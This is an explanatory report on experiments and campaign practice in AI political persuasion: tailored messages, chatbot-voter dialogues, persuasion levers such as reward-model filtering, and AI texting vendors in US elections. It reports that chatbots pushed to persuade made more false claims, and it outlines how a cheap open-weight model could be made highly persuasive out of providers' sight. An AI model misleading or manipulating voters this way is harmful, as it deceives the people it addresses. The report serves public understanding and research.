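The relevant comparison is between GPT-4 with and without personal data. The original article reported this difference as statistically significant (P = 0.04) because of a calculation error. In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported that the correct odds were 48.7% higher with personal data, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6% (P = 0.07). By the same conversion as before, GPT-4 with the data would be more persuasive than GPT-4 without it about 60% of the time, but the results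 are compatible with anything from 49% to 69%. Salvi and colleagues now say they cannot conclusively attribute GPT-4's advantage to personalization.

A gain of that size would matter if it were real, but the debates were an odd setting in which to look for one. Unlike voters texting with a campaign, participants had to argue for an assigned side, and in every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, they tended to end up more convinced of it. The experiment may therefore have partly measured how well an opponent keeps people from persuading themselves of their assigned position. On the topics people felt most strongly about, even the advantage over humans was not statistically significant.

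### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the experiments compared. Suppose message A, written for group 1, moves group 1 by 6 points and group 2 by 4, while message B, written for group 2, moves both groups by 3. The average effect is 4.5 points if each group gets the message written for it and 3.5 if the messages are swapped. Matching appears to work in this comparison, but sending A to everyone would produce an average effect of 5 points.

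In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, messages tailored to the right person did better on average than messages tailored to the wrong one, although not significantly, and an untargeted message did better than both. Simchon and colleagues compared better-matched messages with worse-matched ones, so their positive result is compatible with targeting having no advantage over an untargeted message. Tappin and colleagues compared targeting with the best single ad, which is the comparison a campaign cares about.

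The effect of tailoring also depends on which traits are used. Knowing a voter's party helps if Democrats and Republicans respond best to different arguments about the same policy, but occupation or religion may have nothing to do with which argument for sanctions on China works best. Tappin and colleagues' model learned which traits mattered from thousands of responses, while GPT-4 had to rely on its existing associations with the labels it was given.

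Debate could increase or reduce the advantage of having personal data. It gives the model several chances to use the data, but each reply also reveals what the person cares about, so even a model without a profile can adapt. Salvi and colleagues found little difference in style between GPT-4's arguments with and without personal data. They suspect that the data changed which points GPT-4 raised, but they haven't shown this.

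Finally, the experiments differ greatly in size. Salvi and colleagues compared GPT-4 with and without personal data, using 150 debates of each kind. If opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points on a 100-point scale, a simple comparison of two groups that small has a margin of error of nearly 7 points. In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, about 5,500 people read tailored messages and 1,400 read untargeted ones. Their result deserves much more weight for one-way messages such as campaign emails.

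There is also little evidence overall. A December 2025 review by Hölbling and colleagues of research on AI persuasion included only one study that explicitly tested personalization.

### What remains of the fear

In surveys, giving an LLM a few facts about each voter has added between zero and about two points to the effect of a generic message, and the higher end of that range is a guess from small or indirect studies. These results do not support the fear that an LLM can use such facts to find the words that will sway a particular voter. The generic messages moved people by several points on some issues. On climate policy, LSE's *Nano-targeting or mass appeal* (2025) concluded that broad appeals can shift attitudes without showing different people different aspects of a policy. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* calls fears about AI in elections overblown, partly because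 campaigns have trouble reaching their intended audiences.

Better data could make tailoring more effective. Salvi and colleagues expect larger effects from tailoring messages to psychological traits or from using models trained for the task. An AI assistant that remembers months of conversations has far more information about its user than a voter database does, but campaigns do not normally have access to those conversations. *Tailored to you* (2026) studies the effects of such memory on personal advice, not politics.

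A well-funded campaign could also combine the two approaches by having an LLM write hundreds of ads and then testing them on tens of thousands of people, as Tappin and colleagues tested theirs. The campaign would probably end up with a few versions for large groups, such as one for each party, which campaigns have long been able to produce without AI.

Tailored messages can do harm even when they are no more persuasive than generic ones. A candidate could privately promise farmers more irrigation water and anglers fuller rivers, without either group seeing what the other was told. Some providers' policies restrict political targeting, but an LLM makes it easy to write a different promise for every group. None of these experiments measured what happens when a campaign does that.

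## Experiments on conversations between voters and chatbots

Unlike an email or leaflet, a chatbot can ask why a voter disagrees and respond to the answer. Canvassers can too, but they are expensive. Several large experiments have tested whether LLMs can persuade voters through text conversations, and most found larger effects than single messages produce.

### How the experiments work

Participants rate their support for a candidate or policy, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchange typed messages for several minutes with a model instructed to argue for one side, and rate their support again. A control group talks with a model about something unrelated to politics, or has no conversation. Participants express their own views, unlike those in Salvi and colleagues' debates, who argued for an assigned side.

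Collecting a rating before the conversation makes the estimate more precise, because researchers can adjust for existing differences between people. In the earlier example, with 1,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of 30 points, the margin of error was 2.6 points. If the first and second ratings have a correlation r of 0.8, the adjustment multiplies this margin by √(1 − r²) = 0.6, which reduces it to about 1.6 points. However, people remember the rating they gave a few minutes earlier, and some may change it because they think the researchers want them to. A control group doesn't fully solve this, because nobody tried to persuade its members.

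### Conversations about candidates

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran the main experiments involving real candidates and published them in December 2025 as *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. About two months before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant a chatbot that supported one of the two. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the chatbots were instructed to be positive, respectful and factual, and participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the conversations lasted roughly six minutes.

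The researchers repeated the experiment around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, gives these results for people who initially opposed the chatbot's candidate:

| Election | Candidates | Participants | Shift toward the chatbot's candidate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2024 | Harris, Trump | 2,306 | 3.9 toward Harris, 1.51 toward Trump |
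| Canada, 2025 | Mark Carney, Pierre Poilievre | 1,530 | about 10 |
| Poland, 2025 | Rafał Trzaskowski, Karol Nawrocki | 2,118 | about 10 |

People who already supported the candidate moved less, partly because their support was already high. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the typical US effect at 2 to 3 points.

Waldron describes the shift toward Harris as roughly four times the effect of ads tested in 2016 and 2020. But the pro-Trump chatbot shifted voters by only 1.51 points, close to the 1.2 points by which ads moved a candidate's favorability in Coppock and colleagues' experiments. Chen and colleagues object that such comparisons mix experiments with different participants and settings.

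The researchers also asked about voting intentions. Senior author David Rand said that about one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland reported a change, and one in 25 in the US, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. Nobody checked how the respondents later voted.

The smaller US effect fits Broockman and Kalla's finding that messages about a candidate work better when voters know less about that candidate. By 2024, Americans had been hearing about Trump as a candidate for nine years. Lin and colleagues also tested a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, an issue with no party label, and found an effect of more than 10 points. But party labels can't fully explain the smaller US effect, because the Canadian and Polish candidates had them too.

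Chatbots were more persuasive when they discussed policy than when they discussed the candidate's personality, and they became much less persuasive when the researchers barred them from using facts. Most of their factual claims were accurate, but in all three countries, chatbots supporting the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims than those supporting the left-wing or centrist one. An AI model did the fact-checking, and politically balanced groups of ordinary people confirmed the pattern. Every chatbot had instructions to be factual, so a campaign that gives its chatbot the same instructions could still misinform voters.

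### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, also published in December 2025, shows which features of a chatbot most affect how persuasive it is. Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments with UK adults between December 2024 and May 2025. They report 76,977 participants, but this counts some people more than once, and 42,357 different people took part. Participants talked with 19 models about 707 political positions, for nine minutes on average. The researchers randomly varied the model, its training, its instructions and its access to personal data to estimate the effect of each separately.

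| Change to the chatbot | Effect before the change (points) | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power to train the model | 10.6 | 1.59 |
| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of its August 2024 version | 8.6 | 3.50 |
| Reward model added to an open-weight model | 7.3 | 2.32 |
| Reward model added to a commercial model | 9.8 | 0.63 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.29 |
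| Personal data about the participant | 8.5 | 0.43 |

The persuasive effect grew by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model. This relationship was clear among open-weight models that the researchers had given identical conversational training, but not among commercial models (0.32 points per tenfold increase, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85). The March 2025 version of GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, both thought to be considerably larger. It also outperformed an earlier version of GPT-4o by more than the gain predicted from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The researchers could not see what OpenAI had changed in the newer version's training.

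To make open-weight models more persuasive, the researchers first trained them to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations they had collected. This increased persuasion by 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant.

A reward model worked better. The researchers took 56,283 conversations in which they knew how far the person's opinion had moved, and trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict that movement from the conversation so far. At each turn of a new conversation, the chatbot drafts at least 12 replies, the reward model scores them, and the participant sees only the highest-scoring one. The chatbot itself does not change. Adding this filter to Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop, raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, according to Hackenburg and colleagues' preprint. That matched or exceeded the effect of the August 2024 version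 of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained much less, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for picking the best one to make much difference.

A vendor could therefore build a highly persuasive chatbot without any provider seeing its conversations. Running the small model would be cheap, but the vendor would first need tens of thousands of conversations with people whose opinions it had measured before and after. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in this research, does not share its transcripts with third parties. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* attributes this partly to the risk that transcripts labeled with opinion changes could help others train persuasion models.

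**Instructions.** Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight sets of instructions for the model. The simplest was just to be as persuasive as possible. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive. Instructions to appeal to the person's moral values, or to draw out the person's views before arguing, did worse than the simplest instructions. The experiment tested only models, so these techniques may still work when people use them.

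Some models received the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and others also received nine further facts, such as age and party. Tailoring the conversation to this information added 0.43 points on average (0.22 to 0.64), and no method of tailoring added more than one point. This is the most precise estimate available of tailoring's effect in a conversation.

Most of the changes that made chatbots more persuasive also led them to make more factual claims. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when instructed to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. Each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasiveness between versions of the chatbot. However, the researchers randomly assigned the instructions, not the number of claims, and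 instructions that add facts may also change the tone or structure of the argument.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what a campaign could achieve with the best combination of these features. In the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive, the effect was 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. The effect was 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed.

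### Why accuracy falls

A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from these conversations on a scale from 0 to 100. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. The researchers counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate, and 81% did.

The chatbots were less accurate in the most persuasive settings. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the figure fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The reward model also reduced accuracy, by about 2 percentage points. In the 500 most persuasive conversations, the chatbots made an average of 22.5 claims, 30% of which were inaccurate. That is nearly seven false or doubtful claims per conversation, compared with about one in a typical conversation.

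Waldron reports Rand's explanation that a chatbot pushed to produce more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts making them up. On this account, false claims are a side effect and do not themselves make the chatbot more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues tried to test this by telling one model to fabricate information. The model did not become more persuasive, but its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test. Their comparison across all conditions is better evidence. After adjusting for the total number of claims, they found that chatbots that made more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive.

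False claims don't seem to reduce persuasion either. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People who read a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel that their conversation partner had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05). A campaign therefore can't count on voters to notice when its chatbot is wrong.

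A campaign could probably make a chatbot more accurate without making it much less persuasive. Training models to imitate successful conversations raised the accuracy of their claims by nearly 5 percentage points and did not change their persuasiveness. In the models tested, accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose, but better fact-checking might weaken this pattern.

### Conversation or information?

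If facts persuade people, conversation itself might add little to a chatbot's persuasiveness. Argyle and colleagues tested this using the Elaboration Likelihood Model, a theory that people change their minds more, and for longer, when they think hard about a message. Conversation should make them think harder than reading does.

Their experiments included two kinds of six-turn conversation. In one, GPT-4 argued against the participant's position. In the other, it used a counseling technique called motivational interviewing, offering no arguments and asking questions to help people find their own reasons to change. Direct argument worked about as well as a single generic message. Motivational interviewing was often the weakest approach and had no significant effect on views about immigration. Its weak performance fits the idea that people respond to new information.

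Hackenburg and colleagues overstate how sharply this result contrasts with the 41 to 52% advantage they found for conversation over a single message. In the experiments by Argyle and colleagues, a message moved opinion by roughly 3 points. An advantage of that size would add 1.2 to 1.6 points, which is too little for those experiments to detect reliably.

### Chatbots against skilled people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports experiments from October 2025 to May 2026 in which UK participants discussed one of ten policies with a model or a person, without being told which. The models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, had an average effect of about 13 points. The human persuaders had strong incentives, including a top prize of £1,000 open to all but the randomly chosen members of the public.

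| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching them. During coaching, they practiced against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations over their careers.

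The AI's advantage came from writing more text in less time. It replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and message length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). It also made fewer claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37. Because the researchers changed speed and length together, they could not tell how much each contributed.

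These conditions put the people at a disadvantage because they could not paste in prepared answers or type while waiting for a reply, and the canvassers were working in writing instead of on a doorstep. A campaign volunteer with a good file of stock answers might narrow the gap. Even so, the experiment gives a campaign good reason to think a chatbot can replace people who answer voters by text.

### Chatbots against campaign ads

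In August 2025, Chen and colleagues directly compared chatbots with video ads in a study of 12,988 Americans recruited online. On one issue, whether unauthorized immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition, some participants watched a 30- to 60-second video arguing in favor and others talked with one of four chatbots. The video raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3.

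On the other issue, a $15 minimum wage, chatbots arguing against the increase had an effect of 13.6 percentage points. The video for this issue failed to play, so the researchers estimated its effect at 5.9 points from an earlier experiment, which makes this comparison less reliable than the one on tuition.

These effects are much larger than the one or two points that candidate ads achieve in surveys, but the ads in this experiment also had large effects, so it is more informative to compare the chatbot with those ads. On tuition, a chatbot was about one and a half times as persuasive as a video. The chatbot also took more of people's time. The median participant was shown 614 words from the chatbot, which take two to three minutes to read, and typed 68 words. Per minute, the video may have been more effective.

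In November 2025, Chen and colleagues tested newer models on another 6,157 people, with each chatbot arguing against the participant's own view. Net of the control group, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 18.7% of people across the line between supporting and not supporting the policy, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5, 14.7% for Gemini 3 and 11.8% for Grok 4. Effects varied so much by issue and side that most of this ranking is uncertain. Claude's lead over Grok is more certain, because it was clear on the minimum wage and also appeared in the August experiment. The models almost never refused the task. In one conversation, Claude discussed both sides instead of trying to persuade.

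In the same experiments, Chen and colleagues tried Hackenburg and colleagues' instructions to use facts and found no overall benefit. GPT-5's effect fell from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points, while Claude's and Grok's rose slightly. Conversations that cited more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. Those in which the chatbot urged people to act, for instance by calling a representative, were much more persuasive. However, the persuasion may have come first, since a chatbot might suggest a phone call only once someone agrees. Lin and colleagues found that explicit calls to vote were among the less persuasive techniques.

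The disagreement may come partly from what the researchers counted, since a message can contain many factual claims without naming a source or giving a number. The experiments with debaters and canvassers used newer models than Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiments, and the number of claims again closely tracked persuasiveness. But one set of instructions may not work for every model, so a campaign may need to test again each time it switches.

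### From opinions to actions

Campaigns often want supporters to take actions such as donating or voting. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. Participants counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website. Talking with the chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

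The chatbots that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. Instructing a chatbot to use facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures, increasing the share of people who signed by 16.2 percentage points. Combining all the strategies increased it by 23.7 points. The researchers found no correlation between the effects on opinions and on signatures, but they compared only 15 versions of the chatbot in one experiment and eight in the other, so a moderate correlation remains possible.

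Most of the people who signed the petition already supported it, though opinions changed mainly among those who had not. A campaign might therefore gain more from a chatbot that encourages its own supporters than from one that argues with opponents. But voting takes considerably more effort than signing a petition online, so the same may not hold for turnout.

### How long the effects last

Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the effect Lin and colleagues found in the US remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues also recontacted some of their participants after a month and found that 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

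*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* has the longest follow-up. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 people rated the same issues again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, not distinguishable from zero. The AI's remaining effect is evidence that people were not simply giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, although such answers may explain some of the 11-point drop.

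The follow-ups suggest that opinions drift back quickly at first and then more slowly. An effect that shrank by 60% every month would leave almost nothing after ten months, but about 14% remained. A campaign would therefore do best to hold its conversations shortly before people vote, but Kalla and Broockman found that voters in general elections are hardest to persuade at that time.

### Paid to talk

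As in the experiments on single messages, the researchers paid people to take part. Argyle and colleagues paid $3, and participants in the experiments with debaters and canvassers earned about £12 an hour. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants could stop after two turns and keep their fee, but they continued for seven on average, so many apparently found the conversation worthwhile. Unlike a voter who receives an unexpected text from a campaign, they had also already sat down to complete a survey and passed a short writing test. According to Waldron, Rand calls getting people to engage with a chatbot a high bar.

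The voters who reply will probably be unusual. Besides supporters, they may include opponents who want an argument. The voters in between, whom the campaign most wants to reach, may have the least interest in discussing politics with a machine. The experiments provide little evidence about them, because researchers could not measure the opinions of people who never took part.

A campaign's chatbot also speaks for a candidate, which may make people trust it less. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 was less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased. It was arguing for the consensus view among economists, which is easier to present as neutral than the case for a Senate candidate. Lin and colleagues' chatbots shifted the views of voters who knew the chatbots' aim, but those voters heard from only one side.

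A campaign could address most of these problems by running a field experiment in which it randomly chose which voters to invite into a conversation and counted everyone it invited, including those who didn't reply. None of the experiments described here used this design.

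## What campaigns have done with language models

By the 2026 midterms, US campaigns were using LLMs for tasks ranging from meeting notes to text conversations with voters. The evidence comes from surveys of consultants, spending reports filed with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), interviews with people in the business, and figures from companies that sell AI services. The surveys are fairly good evidence of how campaigns use LLMs for office work, but almost every number about chatbots comes from a vendor or one of its clients.

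### Office work

The American Association of Political Consultants, a trade group, surveyed 213 of its members in March 2026. According to its report, *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026), 57% used AI for work every day, up from 34% a year earlier, and 83% used it at least once a week.

The increase of 23 percentage points is too large to be chance, since the margin of error on the difference is about 9 points. But the two samples differed. In the earlier survey, AAPC (2025), 61 of the 200 respondents were lapsed members. If lapsed members used AI half as often as the others, the 2025 figure without them would have been about 40%, and the increase would shrink to 17 points. Consultants who like AI may also have been more likely to answer a survey about it.

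Consultants can use AI daily without sending voters AI-written messages that often. Asked how AI had been most valuable, 38% of the 2026 respondents chose drafting proposals, presentations and other internal material, and 37% chose summarizing or analyzing research, news or transcripts. Across both survey years, 20 to 26% chose writing emails, texts or fundraising appeals. Only 11% said AI was a core part of the services they delivered to clients. Agents, AI tools that carry out several steps on their own, were still unusual. Thirteen percent used them regularly, and another 26% had experimented with them.

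In May 2026, Anchor Change, the consulting firm of former Meta executive Katie Harbath, ran a smaller survey of 68 campaign professionals and three writers of political newsletters. *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI*, published in Campaigns & Elections, reports that about two-thirds used AI for research, 59% for drafting and 53% to generate ad creative. Only 22% used it to target voters, and 18% used it for chatbots or automated replies to voters. That 18% is about 12 people, and some of their automated replies may have been canned answers that didn't involve an LLM.

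The two surveys only partly support the claim, stressed in reports on both, that campaigns use AI mostly behind the scenes. A consultant who finds AI most valuable for summarizing transcripts may still use it to write every fundraising email, and more than half of Anchor Change's respondents used it for drafting.

### Writing emails and ads

In a September article quoted at length in Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026), the Washington Post reported on payments to OpenAI in campaign finance filings. It found that 39 congressional candidates had reported paying for a subscription during the election cycle, and that about 30 political action committees (PACs) and parties had reported payments to the company. The Republican National Committee spent the most, roughly $9,700. Two candidates wrote in their filings that they had used the subscription for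 advertising, which OpenAI's policy prohibits. Another candidate disclosed using AI to draft and personalize messages or create synthetic media, but didn't name the software.

Filings are the strongest evidence of who bought what, because the law requires campaigns to report their spending. But they are a poor measure of how much campaigns use AI. At an illustrative price of $25 per person per month, $9,700 would pay for about 19 people over 20 months, and those people might have used the AI to write thousands of emails or none. The Dallas Express' *Chatbots, Deepfakes, And Super PACs* reports smaller payments of $220.70 from a House campaign in Washington State to OpenAI, $2,614 from a Texas PAC to Anthropic, and $191.88 from Colin Allred's Senate campaign in Texas to the transcription service Otter.ai.

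The count of 39 candidates is best treated as a minimum. Three-quarters of the AAPC's respondents used ChatGPT, and a candidate whose consultant writes emails with it would report paying the consultant, not OpenAI. Consultants told the Post that the filings understate use. They also expected campaigns to leave more AI-generated ads to super PACs, outside groups that already run many negative ads.

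Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told the Post that people mostly use AI to write emails, ad copy and scripts, but that "no one is going to go around saying, 'I'm using AI.'" Wilson runs the Center for Campaign Innovation, which encourages conservative campaigns to adopt new technology, so he has reason to present AI use as normal. Anchor Change's survey figures on drafting match his account, but he helped conduct the survey.

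Some companies sell writing tools made for campaigns. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America*, an October 2025 overview, lists Quiller, which was building a platform for fundraising emails and texts, and BattlegroundAI and Chorus AI, which generate ads for progressive groups. Tech for Campaigns, a nonprofit that helps Democrats, claims that AI cut its drafting time for fundraising solicitations by a third in 2024. That is believable, given how quickly LLMs write, but it does not show that the solicitations raised more money.

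### Many versions and simulated voters

A campaign can also use an LLM to write many versions of the same ad. According to Schneier on Security, the Republican firm Push Digital Group uses AI to create hundreds of ad variants for its clients. The claim is plausible because variants are easier to produce than to test. Testing 300 of them on 1,000 people each would take 300,000 participants.

Some Republican campaigns are trying to avoid this expense by testing messages on simulated voters. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* described the practice in April 2026. The company Aaru creates a set of AI agents meant to resemble the voters in an area. A campaign can poll the agents about a candidate or have them predict how voters would respond to an ad. Another platform, MiroFish, uses polls and news stories to forecast how simulated people would react to an event such as the end of the Iran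 war.

Republicans who have used Aaru told Axios that it represents an area's voters well and is much faster and cheaper than polling. Their impressions are weak evidence, because a campaign that skips the poll has nothing to check the simulation against. A proper test would have the simulated voters rank a set of ads, then compare that ranking with the results of a randomized experiment on real voters. There is reason to doubt the simulation would do well. In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, tailoring GPT-4's messages to readers' traits did not make them measurably more persuasive, and simulated voters may depend on similar associations between people's traits and what persuades them. If so, a campaign could choose ads that persuade simulated voters but not real ones.

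There is less evidence that campaigns write a separate message for each voter. Anchor Change describes one system under development on the progressive side. After talking to someone at the door, a canvasser records a voice memo. An AI agent transcribes it, notes which issues the voter raised, drafts a follow-up text in the candidate's voice and places the draft in the campaign's texting software. The model works from what the voter has just said matters to them, whereas in most of the tailoring researchers have tested, it has to guess this from age or occupation. It is unknown whether this makes the follow-up more persuasive.

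### How an AI texting service works

Texting is where campaigns have most clearly put LLMs in direct contact with voters. Convos, a company that launched in 2025 under the name PubSent, is the best-documented vendor. Its founders, Tom Carroll and Andrew Missey, have described the service in several interviews. It works roughly as follows:

1. The campaign gives Convos the candidate's biography, platform and policy positions, along with information about events.
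2. Convos uses this material to set up an AI agent that will answer questions about the candidate.
3. Convos sends a "starter text" to the voters the campaign wants to reach. The text is short, introduces the sender and asks a question. Missey told Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* that the company encourages campaigns to disclose the AI at this point.
4. If the voter replies, the agent answers. Carroll says it responds within 30 seconds and in any language. Missey says it recognizes when someone wants the texts to stop.
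5. After a few exchanges, the agent can ask the voter to donate, volunteer or click a link.
6. Convos tells the campaign which questions and complaints came up most often. The voter can text the same number again at any time until the election.

Other vendors divide the work similarly. Wilson said in NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* that a person almost always writes and sends the first text, and the AI responds when the recipient replies.

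In a September 2026 opinion article, *AI Is Changing What Campaigns Should Expect From Voter Outreach*, Missey argued that a request is far more likely to succeed after some rapport than in a first message. Missey cited no test of this, and the petition experiments did not compare asking early with asking late.

Carroll told NPR that by July 2026 Convos had worked with about 50 campaigns that year, up from 10 in 2025, and was aiming for more than 100. Most clients of such companies prefer not to be named. Ace Parsi, a Democrat who ran for a House seat in West Virginia, is an exception. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) quotes Parsi as being "personally pretty against AI," but the campaign used AI chatbots to text voters as another way to make people feel that someone was listening to them.

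### The Wisconsin Supreme Court race

In spring 2026, a group called Defend Our Courts hired Convos to help elect Chris Taylor, a liberal judge, to the Wisconsin Supreme Court. Its cofounder, Joe Bachman, told Wisconsin Public Radio that most residents were still unsure whom to support less than two months before the vote (*Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election*, 2026). The race was a sensible place to try a chatbot because Wisconsin's judicial elections are officially nonpartisan, with no party labels on the ballot.

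Defend Our Courts texted voters it had identified as undecided. One of the texts introduced its sender as "a virtual assistant" and offered to answer questions about Taylor's record. Convos had supplied the agent with Taylor's voting history and policy positions, and with details about the election that voters asked for. Taylor's campaign did not run the effort, so the AI was answering questions about a candidate who had not approved its answers. A spokesperson told Wisconsin Public Radio that the campaign couldn't control what outside groups did.

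Accounts differ on how many people talked with it. Defend Our Courts told Wisconsin Public Radio that more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000 responded. Deseret News reported in May that Convos had messaged more than 1 million voters and generated more than 10,000 conversations in less than three weeks. If the 10,000 includes replies such as "who is this?" or "stop", there were fewer real conversations, perhaps far fewer.

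Taylor won by a wide margin. Neither the margin nor the number of replies shows what the chatbot contributed, because Defend Our Courts has reported no comparison with similar voters who got no text. The group had 1.1 million names, so it could have left out a random tenth with almost no downside and later compared turnout using public records. To measure persuasion, it would also have had to survey both groups.

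### How many voters reply

Vector Political is another firm that specializes in AI texting. Marty Santalucia, a partner in the firm, told NPR in July 2026 that it had sent 2.5 million texts across several campaigns that year and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations.

| Vendor | Texts | Responses or conversations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convos in Wisconsin | Over 1.1 million recipients | Over 10,000 | About 0.9% |
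| Vector Political, 2026 to July | 2.5 million messages | 20,000 to 30,000 | 0.8 to 1.2% |

The ratios are very similar, but they may not measure the same thing. NPR reports that about 5 to 10% of people respond to the texts and that 10 to 20% of those who respond exchange ten or more. If Vector had sent each of its 2.5 million texts to a different person, 125,000 to 250,000 people would have replied, and 12,500 to 50,000 of them would have exchanged at least ten texts. Vector's count of conversations falls within the second range, so the firm probably counts only longer exchanges. On the same assumptions, at least 55,000 people in Wisconsin should have replied. Either voters there replied at an unusually low rate, or the figure of 10,000 leaves out the shortest answers.

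Missey's article uses a more flattering example, in which a campaign sends 100,000 messages and has to handle 20,000 replies. This 20% response rate is about 22 times the ratio in Wisconsin.

The vendors' numbers are modest, even if accurate. Convos in Wisconsin and Vector across all its campaigns reported at most about 40,000 conversations, fewer than Hackenburg and colleagues collected from paid participants in the UK. The exchanges also tend to be shorter than those in the experiments, which averaged seven turns. At least 80% of Vector's respondents stopped before ten texts, which is five turns if half the texts come from the voter.

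Missey says some people talk longer when they know they are texting with an AI, but describes this as anecdotal. Santalucia says some people have talked to Vector's agent for hours.

Several companies that sell ordinary campaign texting have avoided generative AI. Josh Justice, the CEO of Peerly, told NPR that using the technology to communicate with voters was unethical, but that a disclaimer would help. Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, which works for progressives, worried that a chatbot would give false answers or that people would goad it into saying something horrific in the candidate's voice. Both companies compete with the AI vendors, but Rifkin's concern about accuracy is consistent with the results of the chatbot experiments.

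Campaigns have also tried other kinds of chatbots. Allred's House campaign put one on its website to answer voters' questions, and New York City mayor Zohran Mamdani used chatbots to organize volunteers, according to Deseret News. People who visit a candidate's website are already interested, so these bots attract users more easily but reach fewer undecided voters.

AI phone calls are rarer. In 2023, Shamaine Daniels, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Pennsylvania, used an AI system that could hold a conversation by phone. Three years later, Axios reported that a Republican operative still described AI calls to persuade voters as something to come. One obstacle may be the Federal Communications Commission's restrictions on AI voices in automated calls, imposed after a 2024 robocall imitated Joe Biden and told people not to vote in New Hampshire's primary.

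### Which models the vendors use

None of the published accounts of Convos and Vector names the model behind the service. Carroll told Wisconsin Public Radio that Convos differs from ChatGPT and Gemini, which use LLMs to create new content, because it relies only on data from its client. Carroll was probably describing where the agent gets its facts rather than whether it uses an LLM. A system limited to prewritten answers could hardly respond to every question in every language, and CBS News describes AI texting agents in general as LLMs loaded with campaign-approved material.

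Deseret News and Campaigns & Elections both write that Convos "trains" its AI on a candidate's material. Strictly, training changes a model's weights, but vendors often use the word for giving an existing model documents to consult. That takes minutes and suits a campaign that changes its talking points every week. If Convos works this way, it could be using a commercial model through an API, or it could be running an open-weight model itself, in which case no provider could see how the model is used.

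The consultants' survey suggests that most political AI work runs on general-purpose products and that models built for politics are uncommon. In 2026, 9% of AAPC's respondents used a custom AI tool made for campaigns, down from 12% the year before. Use of Claude rose from 10% to 42% over the same period, and use of Gemini from 28% to 51%.

### Republicans and Democrats

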